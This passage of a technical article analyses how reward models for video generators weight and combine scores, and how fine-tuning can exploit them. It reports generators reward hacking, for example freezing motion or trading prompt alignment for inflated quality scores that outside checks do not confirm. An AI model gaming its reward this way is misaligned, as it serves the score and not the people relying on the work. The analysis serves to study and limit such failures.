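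The team's own results fit this calculation. An unmodified generator, CogVideoX-5B, averaged 0.053 on Dynamic and 0.344 on Physics, both within the maxima above. But He and colleagues report that VisionReward's raw scores mostly lie between −1 and 1, and a sum of non-negative weights can't be negative. The software they ran may use different weights or rescale the total, so users should check the weights in their own copy.

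### Why the regression ignores object motion

A question can have a zero weight for more than one reason. All four sharpness questions also have zero weights, although their answers correlate with human preference at 0.23 to 0.29. They probably add little once the regression includes the question about very refined details, which has a correlation of 0.324 and a weight of 0.429. A generator that blurred its videos would therefore probably still lose points on the detail question.

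Object motion has no such stand-in. Its four correlations with preference are −0.079, −0.024, −0.009 and −0.014. Xu and colleagues write that every answer correlates positively with preference, but their table shows slightly negative values for all eight Dynamic questions. If these values come from the 1,795 pairs used for the regression, chance alone would typically move them about 0.02 from zero, so three of the four object-motion correlations are indistinguishable from zero. People's overall choices had little to do with how much the objects moved, so the negative values don't show that people dislike motion.

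The update rule turns that lack of connection into a zero weight. A weight stays at zero if, averaged over the pairs, the video with the extra yes wins no more often than the other answers already predict. A negative correlation alone doesn't guarantee a zero weight. "Highly dynamic" camera motion correlates with preference at −0.054 but has a positive weight. Perhaps strong camera motion often came with distorted shapes, which people disliked, but among videos with equally intact shapes they slightly preferred the livelier camera. The regression found no such benefit for object motion. Masking also hides how far below zero the weights would otherwise have gone, so the table doesn't show whether people ignored motion or counted it against a video.

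Such a weight is a poor measure of importance, as safety illustrates. People surely object to violent or pornographic videos, but the four safety questions each have a correlation of 0.000 with preference. Probably hardly any of the compared videos contained such material, so the two videos in a pair almost always got the same answers, which cancelled out. The regression measures how much a quality helped to explain choices among videos from three particular generators, but fine-tuning produces different videos. If a generator learns to freeze its subjects, object motion becomes important even if it wasn't in the original pairs, yet its weight remains zero.

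### Repairing a readable score

A reader can find this gap in the table within a few minutes, whereas researchers had to hold frames or shuffle clips and watch the scores to find a comparable weakness in VideoReward. The gap is also easy to fix, because VisionReward's VLM already answers the object-motion questions. If a developer gave each of these four questions a weight of 0.1, the frozen dog would lose 0.4 points without any retraining of the VLM. A developer could also ignore the learned weights within a dimension and report the share of yes answers, a measure Xu and colleagues use to look for biases in image data.

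Both changes have problems. The VLM agrees with annotators on the object-motion questions only 66.5% to 78.0% of the time, and it is least reliable on whether the object is static at all. A generator trained against a larger weight could exploit those mistakes. The developer would also have to choose the new weight without support from the preference data, which favoured zero. The questions also treat more motion as better whatever the prompt says, so the new points would penalise a correct video of a sleeping cat.

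The VLM's answers can also be hard to interpret, even though the weights are readable. The VLM agrees with annotators on whether image quality is "very stable" only 43.1% of the time, yet its answer correlates with preference at 0.313 and has a substantial weight. The answer evidently tracks something people like, but the question's wording is a poor guide to what that is.

### Choosing the dimensions

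VideoScore2 instead makes its judgments readable by explaining them in words. It writes an analysis, typically several hundred words long, and then scores visual quality, text alignment and physical or common-sense consistency from 1 to 5. He et al. trained it on 27,168 videos from more than 20 generators, for which annotators gave scores and short comments. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose AI model, expanded the comments into full analyses and proposed its own scores. When its score differed from the annotator's by two points, the team averaged them. A second model then edited the analyses to fit the final scores, for instance by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". Because VideoScore2 learned from these edited analyses, its own explanations may not show how it reached its scores.

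In an experiment without the final reinforcement-learning stage, training the model to explain itself also made it less accurate at choosing between two videos. It scored 50.79% on VideoGen-RewardBench with ties included, against 54.74% for the version without explanations. It was better at predicting human ratings of single videos, with 39.81% exact matches against 32.17% on the team's own test. Fine-tuning depends mainly on comparisons between videos, so the version with explanations may be worse for that purpose.

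VideoScore2 has no dimension for the amount of motion. Its predecessor, VideoScore, had five dimensions, including dynamic degree, but He and colleagues dropped that one as "mostly prompt-dependent". This is reasonable, because a portrait and a car chase need different amounts of movement. But without that dimension, a video with a frozen subject can lose points only when the prompt asks for an action, since a still picture is clear and breaks no physical law.

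The team's test of VideoScore2 as a selector did not examine this weakness. Six generators each made five videos for each of 500 prompts, and VideoScore2 picked the best of each five. On VBench, its picks for AnimateDiff had higher subject consistency than random ones (94.18 against 91.16) and smoother motion (96.64 against 94.14), but slightly lower aesthetic and imaging quality. A bias toward stiller videos could explain both gains, but fewer distortions could explain them just as well. The test used five VBench measures but not dynamic degree, which could have helped to tell these explanations apart.

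Some newer systems handle differences between prompts by writing new questions for each one, so a checklist for a sleeping cat need not ask for movement. In *WorldAlign* (2026), a VLM reads the starting image and the prompt and writes a checklist, which includes whether the subject makes the intended movement instead of staying still. The reward is the share of yes answers, so the motion question can't end up with a weight of zero. *FIRM-Video* (2026) also breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions but weights them by importance.

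Other teams keep motion as a score of its own. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses six reward models, one of which scores dynamic degree. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) supplements VideoReward's scores with a measurement of how far pixels move between frames. Going by their definitions and, for VisionReward, its published weights, the systems differ in how a frozen subject could lower a score:

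| System | Score that could fall when the subject freezes |
|---|---|
| VideoReward | MQ, where motion is one of six criteria; TA if the prompt names an action |
| VisionReward | Alignment if the prompt names an action; never Dynamic |
| VideoScore2 | Text alignment if the prompt names an action |
| *WorldAlign* | The checklist's question about intended motion |
| *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* | Dynamic degree |

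These choices limit what any later weighting can do. If the prompt is only "a forest at dawn", a clear, plausible video in which no leaf moves can get full marks on all three of VideoScore2's dimensions. Raising the weight of any dimension would not reward the generator for making the leaves move.

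## Adding the scores into one training signal

Most fine-tuning methods need one number per video. Liu and colleagues obtained theirs by putting VideoReward's three scores on a common scale and averaging them, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. In general form:

R = w_V · VQ + w_M · MQ + w_T · TA

Once a developer fixes the weights, the generator learns only from R, and the three scores become a single judge again.

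### Why the sum is a single judge

In the ideal solution of the fine-tuning objective, R simply takes the place of the single score:

p_new(x | y) ∝ p_orig(x | y) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) writes out this solution for any number of rewards, and the individual scores appear only inside the sum. If the original generator produces videos A and B equally often, the fine-tuned one produces them in the ratio

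exp((R_A − R_B) / β)

Training therefore treats two videos with the same total identically, no matter how much their separate scores differ. A network that produced R directly, without scoring separate dimensions, would lead to the same generator.

Maximising several rewards with fixed weights is the same problem as maximising a single reward equal to their weighted sum, with or without a KL penalty. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states this equivalence for reinforcement learning in general.

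Training a separate generator for each score wouldn't restore the separation either. Suppose a developer trains one generator on VQ, one on MQ and one on TA, all from the same original and with the same β. The developer then raises each generator's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies them together. If the weights add up to 1 and each generator has reached its optimum, the product is

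p_orig · exp(w_V · VQ / β) · exp(w_M · MQ / β) · exp(w_T · TA / β)

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this is the weighted-sum solution again, as *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) points out.

The weights act as exchange rates. A generator that loses one point of TA can make up for it with w_T / w_V points of VQ. The rate stays the same however poor the alignment already is, so the sum has no level below which a loss becomes unacceptable. Here is an example in which all three weights are 1:

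| Video | VQ | MQ | TA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: handsome and smooth, ignores the prompt | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B: somewhat above average in everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the scores are in standard deviations from the average and follow a bell curve, A matches its prompt worse than about 98% of videos do, but its total is still higher than B's. With β = 1, the ideal generator favours A over B by a factor of 1.65, and with β = 0.1 by a factor of 148. Averaging the scores instead of adding them keeps the same ranking but divides the gap by three, which has the same effect as tripling β.

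Raising the TA weight above 1.2 would put B ahead, but a version of A that scored 2.5 on both VQ and MQ would then beat B. Even with a TA weight of 2, A would win if it scored above 3 on both. VideoReward has no set maximum score that would rule this out.

VisionReward's total is also a weighted sum, but alignment can contribute at most 2.348 points and the other dimensions together at most 3.929. If a developer multiplied the alignment weights by 1.7, the other dimensions could no longer make up for a complete loss of alignment, though they could still make up for a partial one.

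A weighted sum doesn't force the generator to give up quality on one dimension to gain it on another, since a video with 2 points on every dimension beats both A and B. The danger is that videos like A may be easier for the generator to learn than videos that are good on every dimension, and only experiments can show whether they are.

### What a preference label keeps

Flow-DPO gives the generator even less information than the total score would. VideoReward's label for each training pair shows only which video has the higher average, not how large the difference is or which dimension it came from. If A and B were paired, the label would train the generator to prefer the video that does not follow the prompt.

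If the three scores varied independently and by equal amounts, the video with the higher total would have the lower TA score in about 30% of pairs. Real scores often rise and fall together, which would make such pairs rarer.

However, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. The scores are put on a common scale using validation videos from 12 generators, but their spreads may differ among the videos used to train a particular generator. If TA varied only 0.3 times as much as each of the other two scores in those training videos, the video with the higher total would have the lower TA in about 43% of pairs. The labels would then contain almost no information about text alignment, even though its weight was a third.

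### Fine-tuning with equal weights

Liu and colleagues tested the equal-weight average on an internal flow-based generator with about one billion parameters. They compared three ways of using it:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the generator to imitate only the preferred videos.
- Reward-weighted regression (Flow-RWR) also trains by imitation, but it multiplies each video's prediction error by exp(R). With weights of 1, video A from the example would count 1.65 times as much as video B.
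- Flow-DPO also learns from the rejected video in each pair. The team ran it with two versions of the KL penalty.

The table gives win rates on prompts from VideoGen-Eval, a public collection. A win rate is the percentage of prompts for which VideoReward scored the fine-tuned generator's video above the original generator's, so 50 means no change. The last two columns are VBench scores, which use VBench's own prompts and don't involve VideoReward. The quality score combines measures of picture and motion, and the semantic score measures how well the video matches the prompt.

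| Method | VQ | MQ | TA | VBench quality | VBench semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50 | 50 | 50 | 84.37 | 78.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 | 83.13 | 79.04 |
| Flow-RWR | 59.05 | 69.70 | 48.35 | 83.19 | 78.59 |
| Flow-DPO, time-dependent penalty | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 | 81.52 | 78.42 |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 | 84.19 | 80.26 |

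With the time-dependent penalty, the generator won about nine times in ten on visual and motion quality but lost almost three times in four on text alignment, as in the example. With the constant penalty, all three win rates were well above 50%. The judge and the weights were the same in both runs, so the weights alone don't determine whether the generator sacrifices a dimension.

The two imitation methods changed much less. Their TA win rates are slightly below 50%, but with roughly 400 prompts, chance could explain gaps that small.

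### Two versions of the KL penalty

The time-dependent version follows from the mathematics. Flow-DPO adapts Diffusion-DPO, an earlier method for generators that predict noise. In a flow-based generator, the noise x₁, the partly noised video x_t and the direction v are related by

x₁ = x_t + (1 − t) · v

An error in v therefore produces an error in the noise that is (1 − t) times as large, and the squared error shrinks by (1 − t)². Carrying this factor into Flow-DPO's formula gives a penalty weight that varies with the noise level:

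β_t = β · (1 − t)²

This weight is 0.81β for a lightly noised video at t = 0.1, 0.25β at t = 0.5 and 0.01β at t = 0.9. The constant version uses β at every t.

A smaller β lets the network move further from the original before the training loss levels off. At t = 0.9, the time-dependent version has to favour the better video 100 times as strongly, measured by prediction error, to reach the same loss as the constant version. Liu and colleagues conclude that the time-dependent version concentrates training on the noisiest steps and makes the generator vulnerable to reward hacking. Those steps largely determine what a video contains, which may be why text alignment suffered most.

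That explanation is plausible but incomplete. At the start of training, the size of each update is proportional to β_t, so the time-dependent version makes smaller updates at the noisiest steps. Those updates start smaller but continue for longer, and which effect dominates depends on how long training continues. Liu and colleagues also mention uneven training across noise levels as a possible cause, because all noise levels share the same network weights.

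The comparison also doesn't separate the shape of the penalty from its strength. The published settings list a single value, β = 500. If both runs used it, the time-dependent penalty weight averaged only a third of the constant one, since (1 − t)² averages 1/3 over all noise levels. The team did vary β in experiments that optimised TA alone, and the constant version did better at every value. But the researchers saw no reward hacking with either version in those experiments, so the results can't show which feature of the penalty prevented the trade when all three scores were used.

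The runs on TA alone do help to explain where the trade came from. The table shows TA win rates on VideoGen-Eval and on TA-Hard, a set of prompts that the team wrote to be difficult to follow:

| Flow-DPO run | VideoGen-Eval | TA-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| TA alone, time-dependent penalty | 55.95 | 71.83 |
| All three scores, time-dependent penalty | 28.14 | 38.03 |
| TA alone, constant penalty | 65.49 | 84.51 |
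| All three scores, constant penalty | 68.26 | 73.24 |

Under the time-dependent penalty, the generator's text alignment (TA) improved when TA was the only score and worsened when visual quality and motion quality were added to the sum. The generator could therefore learn alignment under this penalty, but it traded alignment for reward from the other scores. With the constant penalty, adding the other two scores made little difference on VideoGen-Eval. TA fell on TA-Hard but stayed well above 50.

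Later studies treat the balance between noise levels as a general problem. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts many fine-tuning methods into one framework, shows that the choice of sampler also changes how strongly training acts at each noise level. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) tracked a generator during fine-tuning with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and found that learning gradually shifted towards middle and low noise, so a balance that suits the start of training may not suit the end. A developer who sees the score on one dimension fall may therefore change that dimension's weight when the problem is actually caused by one of these other settings.

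The good result with the constant penalty also comes from a short, restrained run, so a longer run might still show a trade-off. The team made one pass through the data and trained only small LoRA matrices, because training all the weights could degrade the generator or make it collapse. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that too much Flow-DPO training seriously damaged the videos even while particular dimensions improved.

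### Changing the weights without retraining

Fine-tuning fixes the weights in advance, and a developer who wants different ones has to train again. Liu and colleagues also tried reward guidance, which leaves the generator unchanged and applies the weights while it makes a video. At each denoising step, a reward model scores the unfinished video on all three dimensions, and the program adds the scores with the chosen weights. It then calculates which small change to the video would raise the sum fastest and adjusts the direction of the step accordingly:

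v_guided = v − s · t / (1 − t) · ∇R

Here s sets the strength of the guidance, and the gradient ∇R points in the direction that increases R fastest. Because sampling moves against v, subtracting the gradient raises the reward. The factor t / (1 − t) is 9 at t = 0.9 and about 0.11 at t = 0.1, so guidance acts mostly on the early, noisy steps.

VideoReward needs finished frames, so using it for this would take too much compute. The researchers instead trained a smaller reward model on the generator's early layers, using latents with noise added. The noise was essential. When they guided with the motion score alone on TA-Hard, the model trained on noisy latents reached an MQ win rate of 74.6%. A model trained only on clean latents reached 38.6%, so guidance meant to improve motion made it worse by VideoReward's measure.

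The team then varied the weights:

| Weight on TA | Weight on VQ and on MQ (each) | VQ win rate | MQ win rate | TA win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.56 | 46.48 | 70.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 66.50 | 63.73 | 60.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 68.94 | 67.59 | 53.28 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 86.43 | 93.23 | 26.65 |

From top to bottom, the win rates for visual and motion quality rise and the one for text alignment falls. The rows form a trade-off curve, with each set of weights producing a different combination of scores. The second row improves all three scores, so some weights avoid sacrificing one for another. The last row closely resembles the failed Flow-DPO run, although here the weights left out text alignment altogether.

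The weights predict the results poorly, though. In the third row, TA has three quarters of the total weight and barely improves, while VQ and MQ, with an eighth each, have win rates above two thirds. Lowering the TA weight from 0.8 to 0.6 reduced its win rate by 7.6 points. A developer therefore can't choose weights by deciding, for example, that alignment matters twice as much as motion, but can practically try several settings and choose one based on the results. Guidance makes this much easier because it needs no retraining.

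Weights that work with guidance may not work with fine-tuning. The table has no row for equal weights, but if the TA win rate keeps falling as TA's share shrinks, equal weights would put it between 27% and 53%. Flow-DPO with a constant penalty reached 68% with equal weights.

The first row probably comes from TA-Hard, although Liu and colleagues label the whole table as VideoGen-Eval. Its three figures correspond to 43, 33 and 50 wins out of 71, and most results on TA-Hard fit the same total, while the figures in the other rows don't. If the row does come from TA-Hard, it isn't strictly comparable with the rest, and its MQ figure of 46.48% is too close to 50% to show that guiding by TA alone harms motion. The other three rows still show the trade-off.

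### Grading with the judge used in training

All the win rates above come from VideoReward, which also labelled the training pairs for Flow-DPO. Training on those labels can raise VideoReward's scores by improving the videos or by exploiting its errors, and the win rates don't distinguish between the two. Evaluating guidance this way is slightly less circular because a different network steers the generator, but that network was trained on the same annotators' preferences.

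VBench provides an outside check on the failed run. On VBench's prompts, VideoReward gave the generator with the time-dependent penalty win rates of 87.78% for visual quality and 82.36% for motion, but VBench's quality score fell from 84.37 to 81.52. Both measures showed little change in text alignment on these prompts, with a TA win rate of 51.02% and an almost identical semantic score. At least part of the quality gain therefore existed only in VideoReward's scores, and Liu and colleagues saw severe reward hacking in the videos. The generator had not simply traded alignment for better-looking videos, although the three scores suggested that it had. A developer watching those scores on harder prompts would have noticed the fall in TA but seen no sign of a problem in VQ or MQ.

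In the run with the constant penalty, VBench's quality score fell by 0.18 points and its semantic score rose by 1.80. The VBench total weights quality four times as heavily as the semantic score, but it still rose from 83.19 to 83.41, so the total alone does not show the small loss of quality.

The team also asked people to compare the original generator with the one fine-tuned by Flow-DPO on VideoGen-Eval prompts. Two annotators judged the videos and a third person settled disagreements. *VideoAlign*, a set of reading notes on the paper by an outside reader, gives the percentages from the team's chart. Overall, people preferred the fine-tuned generator's video in 44.0% of comparisons and the original's in 27.0%. The table sets their verdicts on each dimension beside VideoReward's win rates for the constant penalty:

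| | VQ | MQ | TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward's win rate for the fine-tuned generator | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 |
| People preferred the fine-tuned generator | 31.8 | 35.5 | 29.5 |
| People preferred the original | 21.0 | 32.2 | 22.2 |
| Fine-tuned generator's share when ties are left out | 60 | 52 | 57 |
| Share to expect from VideoReward's benchmark accuracy | 71 | 65 | 58 |

Part of the gap between the first and fourth rows is harmless. VideoReward's win rate counts any lead, however small, so a slight improvement on every prompt would produce a win rate near 100% even if people called most of the pairs ties. VideoReward also makes ordinary mistakes, which the last row accounts for by assuming that it is as accurate here as it was on VideoGen-RewardBench.

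For text alignment, the human result is almost exactly what that accuracy predicts. It is 11 points lower than predicted for visual quality and 13 points lower for motion. Fine-tuning may have exploited errors in those two scores that it didn't exploit in text alignment. But VideoReward may also be less accurate on videos from such similar generators than on the benchmark's pairs, which would explain the shortfall without any exploitation.

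The percentages fit whole numbers of votes out of 400. Assuming that total, the fine-tuned generator won on motion by 142 votes to 129, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its leads on visual quality (127 to 84) and text alignment (118 to 89) are harder to explain by chance. Equal weights with a constant penalty thus improved two dimensions, as judged by people, and did no detectable harm to the third. The generator's win rate on motion was 81% under VideoReward, although people could barely see an improvement.

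## Combining scores in group-based reinforcement learning

Flow-DPO used VideoReward's scores only to label pairs of videos. In GRPO, the scores determine each video's advantage over the rest of its group. A developer with several scores can take their weighted sum and normalise it within the group, or normalise each score within the group before taking the weighted sum. The same weights can have very different effects depending on the order.

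### Adding before or after normalising

In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) compute the weighted sum of VideoReward's three scores for each video, then apply the usual GRPO formula to the sums.

The team at Meituan that built the video generator LongCat-Video normalises first, according to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*. Each score gets an advantage of its own, and the total is their weighted sum:

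advantage = sum over scores of weight × (score − group mean) / spread

The usual spread is the score's standard deviation within the group, although LongCat-Video uses a different one.

Here is an example with three videos for one prompt and equal weights:

| Video | MQ | VQ | Sum | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −2 | −1.9 | −1.22 | 0 |
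| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.22 | 0 |

Adding the scores first gives the same advantages as VQ alone, even though MQ carries half the weight. Training therefore makes videos like C more likely, although C has the worst motion. Normalising first gives A an advantage of 1.22 for motion and −1.22 for visual quality, and gives C the reverse. Both totals are zero, so the generator learns nothing from this group.

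The difference comes from the spread of the scores. When a developer adds first, a score's actual influence is

weight × (standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of the sum)

In the example, the standard deviation is 1.63 for VQ and 0.08 for MQ, so VQ counts 20 times as much. MQ would need a weight of 20 to have equal influence. The spread acts as a hidden weight, and it changes from prompt to prompt. If all the videos for one prompt have equally good motion, MQ has no effect, whatever its assigned weight.

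This isn't always a fault. Suppose the numbers in the table are raw VideoReward scores. A leads C by 0.2 points in motion, and VideoReward's formula predicts that annotators would call a tie about 66% of the time, prefer A 20% of the time and prefer C 14% of the time. C leads by four points in visual quality, and the formula predicts that annotators would prefer it 92% of the time. Adding the scores before normalising preserves the difference in size between these two gaps, whereas normalising first gives a barely visible difference in motion the same weight as an obvious one in visual quality.

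The case for normalising scores before combining them is stronger when they come from different judges. The judges' scales may not be comparable, so the judge with the widest range of scores can dominate the combined score.

Adding the scores before normalising also works poorly when they conflict. Suppose videos A, B and C have MQ scores of 2, 0 and −2 and VQ scores of −2, 0 and 2.1. The sums are 0, 0 and 0.1. Normalising them divides by a tiny standard deviation and gives advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, so training strongly favours C, which has the worst motion, because its sum is 0.1 higher. Normalising each score before adding gives advantages of about 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, which have almost no effect.

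The scores are added together whether they are normalised before or after summing. Within any one group, normalising first amounts to a weighted sum with each weight divided by that score's spread, so a high score on one dimension can still offset a low score on another.

### LongCat-Video's four rewards

LongCat-Video has 13.6 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it with GRPO for about 500 steps, using 64 prompts and four videos per prompt at each step. The rewards came from three networks:

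| Reward | Judge | What the judge receives | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | HPSv3 | All frames, with the prompt "A high-quality image" | 1 |
| Visual quality and match with the text | HPSv3 | The frames and the video's caption; only the best 30% of frames count | 1 |
| Motion quality | A fine-tuned VideoReward | Greyscale video | 1 |
| Text alignment | Another fine-tuned VideoReward | Colour video | 1 |

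HPSv3 is an image judge trained on human preferences. The team counts only the best 30% of frames in the second reward because a scene can change over time, so some frames may fit the caption poorly even in a good video. All four rewards have a weight of 1, but HPSv3 supplies two of them and so accounts for half the total weight.

The motion judge receives greyscale video because VideoReward gave higher scores to videos with particular colours. LongCat-Video removed colour during both fine-tuning and scoring, so the judge never learned to rely on it. Greyscale also seems to have reduced overfitting, since the error on held-out videos began to rise later in training than it did with colour. The text-alignment judge needs colour because a prompt may ask for a red car.

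These judges are separate models, not heads of one model. The motion and text-alignment judges both started from VideoReward but have their own fine-tuned weights, and HPSv3 has a different origin. An image that HPSv3 overrates will therefore not necessarily get too high a score from the motion judge. Heads that share a network are more likely to share errors, so LongCat-Video's results are weak evidence of whether each of VideoReward's three scores could limit reward hacking of the others.

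### Dividing by the largest spread

Normalising by each group's spread is risky with only four videos. LongCat-Video's groups are especially uniform, because all four videos start from the same noise and fresh noise enters at only one of the early denoising steps. If their motion scores are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the standard deviation is about 0.007. The best video then gets an advantage of 1.41 for scoring 0.01 above the group mean, a difference that may be only the judge's error.

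For each reward, the team therefore calculates the standard deviation within each group in a training step and uses the largest as the divisor for every group. If the largest for motion is 0.3, the same lead gives an advantage of only 0.03. The team's training curves support this choice over the usual divisor.

This also changes the result in the three-video example. Suppose the largest group spreads in the step are 0.5 for MQ and 2 for VQ. Video A then has an advantage of 0.2 for motion and −1 for visual quality, for a total of −0.8, while video C's total is 0.8. Visual quality outweighs motion because this group's differences in motion are small compared with those in other groups. If the MQ scores had been 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the two advantages would have cancelled out.

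Since every group in a step shares the same divisors, LongCat-Video's method is equivalent to weighting each score by 1 divided by its largest group spread, adding the weighted scores, and subtracting the group mean. The weights adjust automatically at each step, but a single unusual prompt can set them. If one group has twice the motion spread of any other, it halves the influence of motion on all 64 prompts in that step.

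### Evidence that the motion reward helped

When the team optimised HPSv3 alone, the videos became increasingly static. HPSv3 scores each frame separately, so it can't measure movement. A clip that repeats its best frame has an average score equal to that frame's score, and a moving clip with the same best frame can't score higher. According to the report, the motion reward counteracted this tendency, while HPSv3 continued to improve the picture.

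The evidence is a figure with example frames and a set of reward curves. The frames show the static result with HPSv3 alone and livelier videos with all the rewards. The curves show the rewards rising together during training, but they come from the same reward models that training optimised. The report doesn't measure how much movement the videos contained in either run. The comparison also adds a text alignment reward, which can penalise stillness too. The motion reward plausibly explains the livelier videos, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

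In the team's evaluation of the finished generator, evaluators preferred its motion to that of the open generator Wan 2.2 for videos made from text. For videos made from a starting image, its motion rating of 3.59 out of 5 was the lowest of the four generators compared. These ratings don't isolate the effect of the rewards either, because the generators differ in far more than their rewards.

The method sets no minimum for any reward, so the rewards don't constrain one another in the strict sense, though the report also describes them as placing "mutual constraints."

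### Changing the weights

Zheng and colleagues tested two sets of weights on the generator HunyuanVideo 1.5, with the original VideoReward as judge. One set gave all three scores a weight of 1. The other halved the weights of VQ and MQ. This is equivalent to doubling the weight of TA, because dividing by the standard deviation of the sum cancels any factor common to all the weights.

Zheng and colleagues describe their equal weights as matching LongCat-Video's, but only the numbers match. LongCat-Video applies its weights to normalised scores from several judges, including two rewards from HPSv3, whereas Zheng and colleagues apply theirs to raw scores, so the hidden weights act in addition to the equal ones.

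They ran four versions of GRPO in the same software. One was DanceGRPO, a method from 2025 that was among the first to bring GRPO to video. Another was their own, SAGE-GRPO, which adds less noise during sampling and regularly moves the reference point of the KL penalty to a recent version of the generator. The table shows average VideoReward scores after training, for DanceGRPO without a KL penalty and SAGE-GRPO with its moving one:

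| Training | Weights (VQ, MQ, TA) | VQ | MQ | TA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.754 | −0.587 | 1.406 |
| DanceGRPO | 1, 1, 1 | −0.759 | −0.385 | 1.421 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.885 | −0.622 | 1.290 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 1, 1, 1 | −0.788 | −0.425 | 1.430 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.477 | −0.238 | 1.522 |

With equal weights, nearly all of DanceGRPO's gain was in motion. When text alignment was given more weight, all three scores, including text alignment, fell below those of the original generator. For SAGE-GRPO, the same change raised all three scores, including the two whose weights had been halved.

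Zheng and colleagues conclude that emphasising text alignment gives a more reliable target and reduces reward hacking. Their full results only partly support this. They ran nine combinations of method and KL penalty with both sets of weights. Moving the emphasis to text alignment raised TA in four of the nine and lowered it in five, while VQ and MQ each rose in six. The KL penalty seems to matter more. The emphasis on alignment raised the sum of the three scores in all five combinations that had a penalty, but lowered the sum in three of the four without one.

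These appear to be single runs, so some of the differences may be chance. But if the weights controlled the scores directly, doubling a score's relative weight should raise that score more often than not. The team's survey of 29 people can't show the effect of changing the weights, because it compared SAGE-GRPO with its rivals only under the alignment-focused weights. Those surveyed preferred SAGE-GRPO's motion to DanceGRPO's 75.8% of the time.

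### KVPO's mixture of judges

In *KVPO*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned generators that produce long videos block by block. Their reward uses the average HPSv3 score over the frames for visual quality, and VideoReward's scores for motion quality and text alignment. They chose these three complementary dimensions to reduce reward hacking. They added the three scores into a single reward before normalising it within groups of eight videos. The paper doesn't state the weights.

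The results on one of the generators, LongLive, show why the missing weights matter:

| | Visual quality (HPSv3) | MQ | TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos, before | 8.86 | 1.80 | 0.02 |
| Short videos, after | 10.21 | 1.89 | 0.06 |
| Long videos, before | 6.34 | 1.41 | −0.19 |
| Long videos, after | 8.14 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

If the weights were equal, HPSv3 would account for more than 90% of the increase in the total reward in both settings. One would expect this if a judge with a wide range of scores dominated the sum, although visual quality may simply have been easier to improve. The scores have no natural zero, so the percentage gains that Zhang and colleagues report for short videos (15.2%, 5.0% and 200%) are not meaningful. They make text alignment look like the greatest success because a rise of 0.04 points is reported as 200%.

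A survey of 32 participants provides some outside evidence of improvement. KVPO's long videos received the most votes on all three dimensions, ahead of both the original generator and one trained with *Astrolabe*. But VBench's quality score for LongLive's short videos fell slightly, from 81.89 to 81.44. Zhang and colleagues don't report dynamic degree separately, so that score could hide a loss of movement.

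KVPO has two further safeguards. The first is a KL penalty. When the team removed it, all three scores fell well below their original levels on both short and long videos, so using several scores in the reward was not enough to keep training stable. The second safeguard skips an update if none of the eight videos beats a reference video made in the normal way. It compares combined rewards, so a video that moves less than the reference can still pass if it looks better.

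### Rewarding movement directly

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* reports a more informative experiment on its weights. It fine-tunes Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B with a method closely related to GRPO. The method scores groups of eight videos, subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It then multiplies the generator's ordinary prediction error on each video by the result. A positive value trains the network to reproduce the video, and a negative one pushes the network away from it.

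Their standard reward is a weighted sum of five parts:

| Reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| VideoReward's TA | 1.5 |
| VideoReward's MQ | 1.0 |
| Amount of movement | 0.7 |
| HPSv3, general prompt | 0.1 |
| HPSv3, video's caption | 0.1 |

The researchers used HPSv3 instead of VideoReward's VQ because they wanted a measure of appearance based on human preferences. They don't explain the individual weights, but the small ones for HPSv3 make sense given its scale. During training, the average HPSv3 score rose from 1.85 to 10.90, while MQ rose from 0.35 to 1.86. MQ's weight is ten times that of either HPSv3 reward, but the weighted gains were closer, at about 0.9 points for HPSv3 and 1.5 for MQ.

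The movement reward uses RAFT, a network that estimates how far each pixel travels from one frame to the next (its optical flow). It works in four steps:

1. Take eight pairs of neighbouring frames, spread across the clip.
2. For each pair, find the 5% of pixels that move the most and average their movement, m.
3. Divide m by a threshold τ and count anything above 1 as 1.
4. Average the eight results.

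The threshold τ is 6 × (shorter side of the frame / 256), so it grows with the resolution. For this generator's 480 × 832 videos, it is 11.25 pixels per frame. If the fastest pixels move 4.5 pixels in every pair of frames, the reward is 0.4. If they move 11.25 pixels or more, the reward is 1.

Because the reward counts only the fastest 5% of pixels, a video of a small dog running in front of a still background can earn the maximum score. But like VisionReward's Dynamic score, the reward also gives the maximum to a video of a motionless dog filmed with a sweeping camera, and it does not depend on whether the prompt calls for movement.

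The researchers compared three mixtures on VBench:

| Rewards in training | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoReward's TA, MQ and VQ | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| TA and MQ, with HPSv3 in place of VQ | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus the movement reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

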